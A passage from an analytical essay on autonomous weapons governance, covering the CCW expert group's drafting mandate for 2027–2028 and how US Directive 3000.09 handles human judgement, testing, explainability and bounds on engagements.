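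The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after they finish drafting it. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law was sufficient. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol.

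Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay prohibitions. The Swiss view has some basis, since the new mandate covers an instrument itself, rather than only elements of one. The consensus rule already gave Russia and the United States a veto over any future move towards binding rules, although Løvold argues that the outcome gives them one. Supporters of a treaty did, however, fail to secure even a commitment that the instrument would contain prohibitions.

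For at least the next two years, commanders will probably have no new international rule on how much uncertainty is acceptable, so they will rely on existing law and their own governments' policies.

### US Directive 3000.09

The most detailed of these policies is US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human ...". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level suits every weapon and mission. They also distinguish judgement from manual control, so a commander may satisfy the requirement through the limits she sets before launch.

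The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use feasible countermeasures, and must test it again after significant changes. According to CNAS (2023), an annotated text from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, systems must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. Their technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

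Although the Pentagon imposes this last requirement, American diplomats in Geneva reportedly helped to remove similar language. The positions are not strictly contradictory, since a government may accept a duty in its own policy without wanting other states or courts to enforce it. But because the Pentagon already requires explainability, it is hard to argue that the concept is too unclear to require.

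Autonomous weapons must also complete engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If they can't, they must end the engagement or seek the operator's input. Paul Scharre, who helped draft the original 2012 directive, comments in the annotated text that this rule bars the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. A mission of six hours along sixty kilometres of road is bounded, even if its limits are too wide for anyone to know what the drone will meet.

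Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The main exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but the weapon still needs a legal review.

The 25 January 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force in December 2026. Sari (2026), in a separate legal paper, uses it as the source for the current American definitions. Tan argued this year against overhauling those definitions, which also implies that they remain in place. Pressure for speed may affect how officials apply the directive before anyone rewrites it. In a September memo on counter-drone systems, for example, the defence secretary called for faster authorisation of tested software.

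The rule on ending an engagement is useful when the weapon can detect that it has reached a limit. A drone can measure its position and the time, so it can turn back at the edge of its permitted area or at the end of its permitted hour. The rule would not help the villagers in abandoned army lorries, because the drone could encounter them well within both limits.
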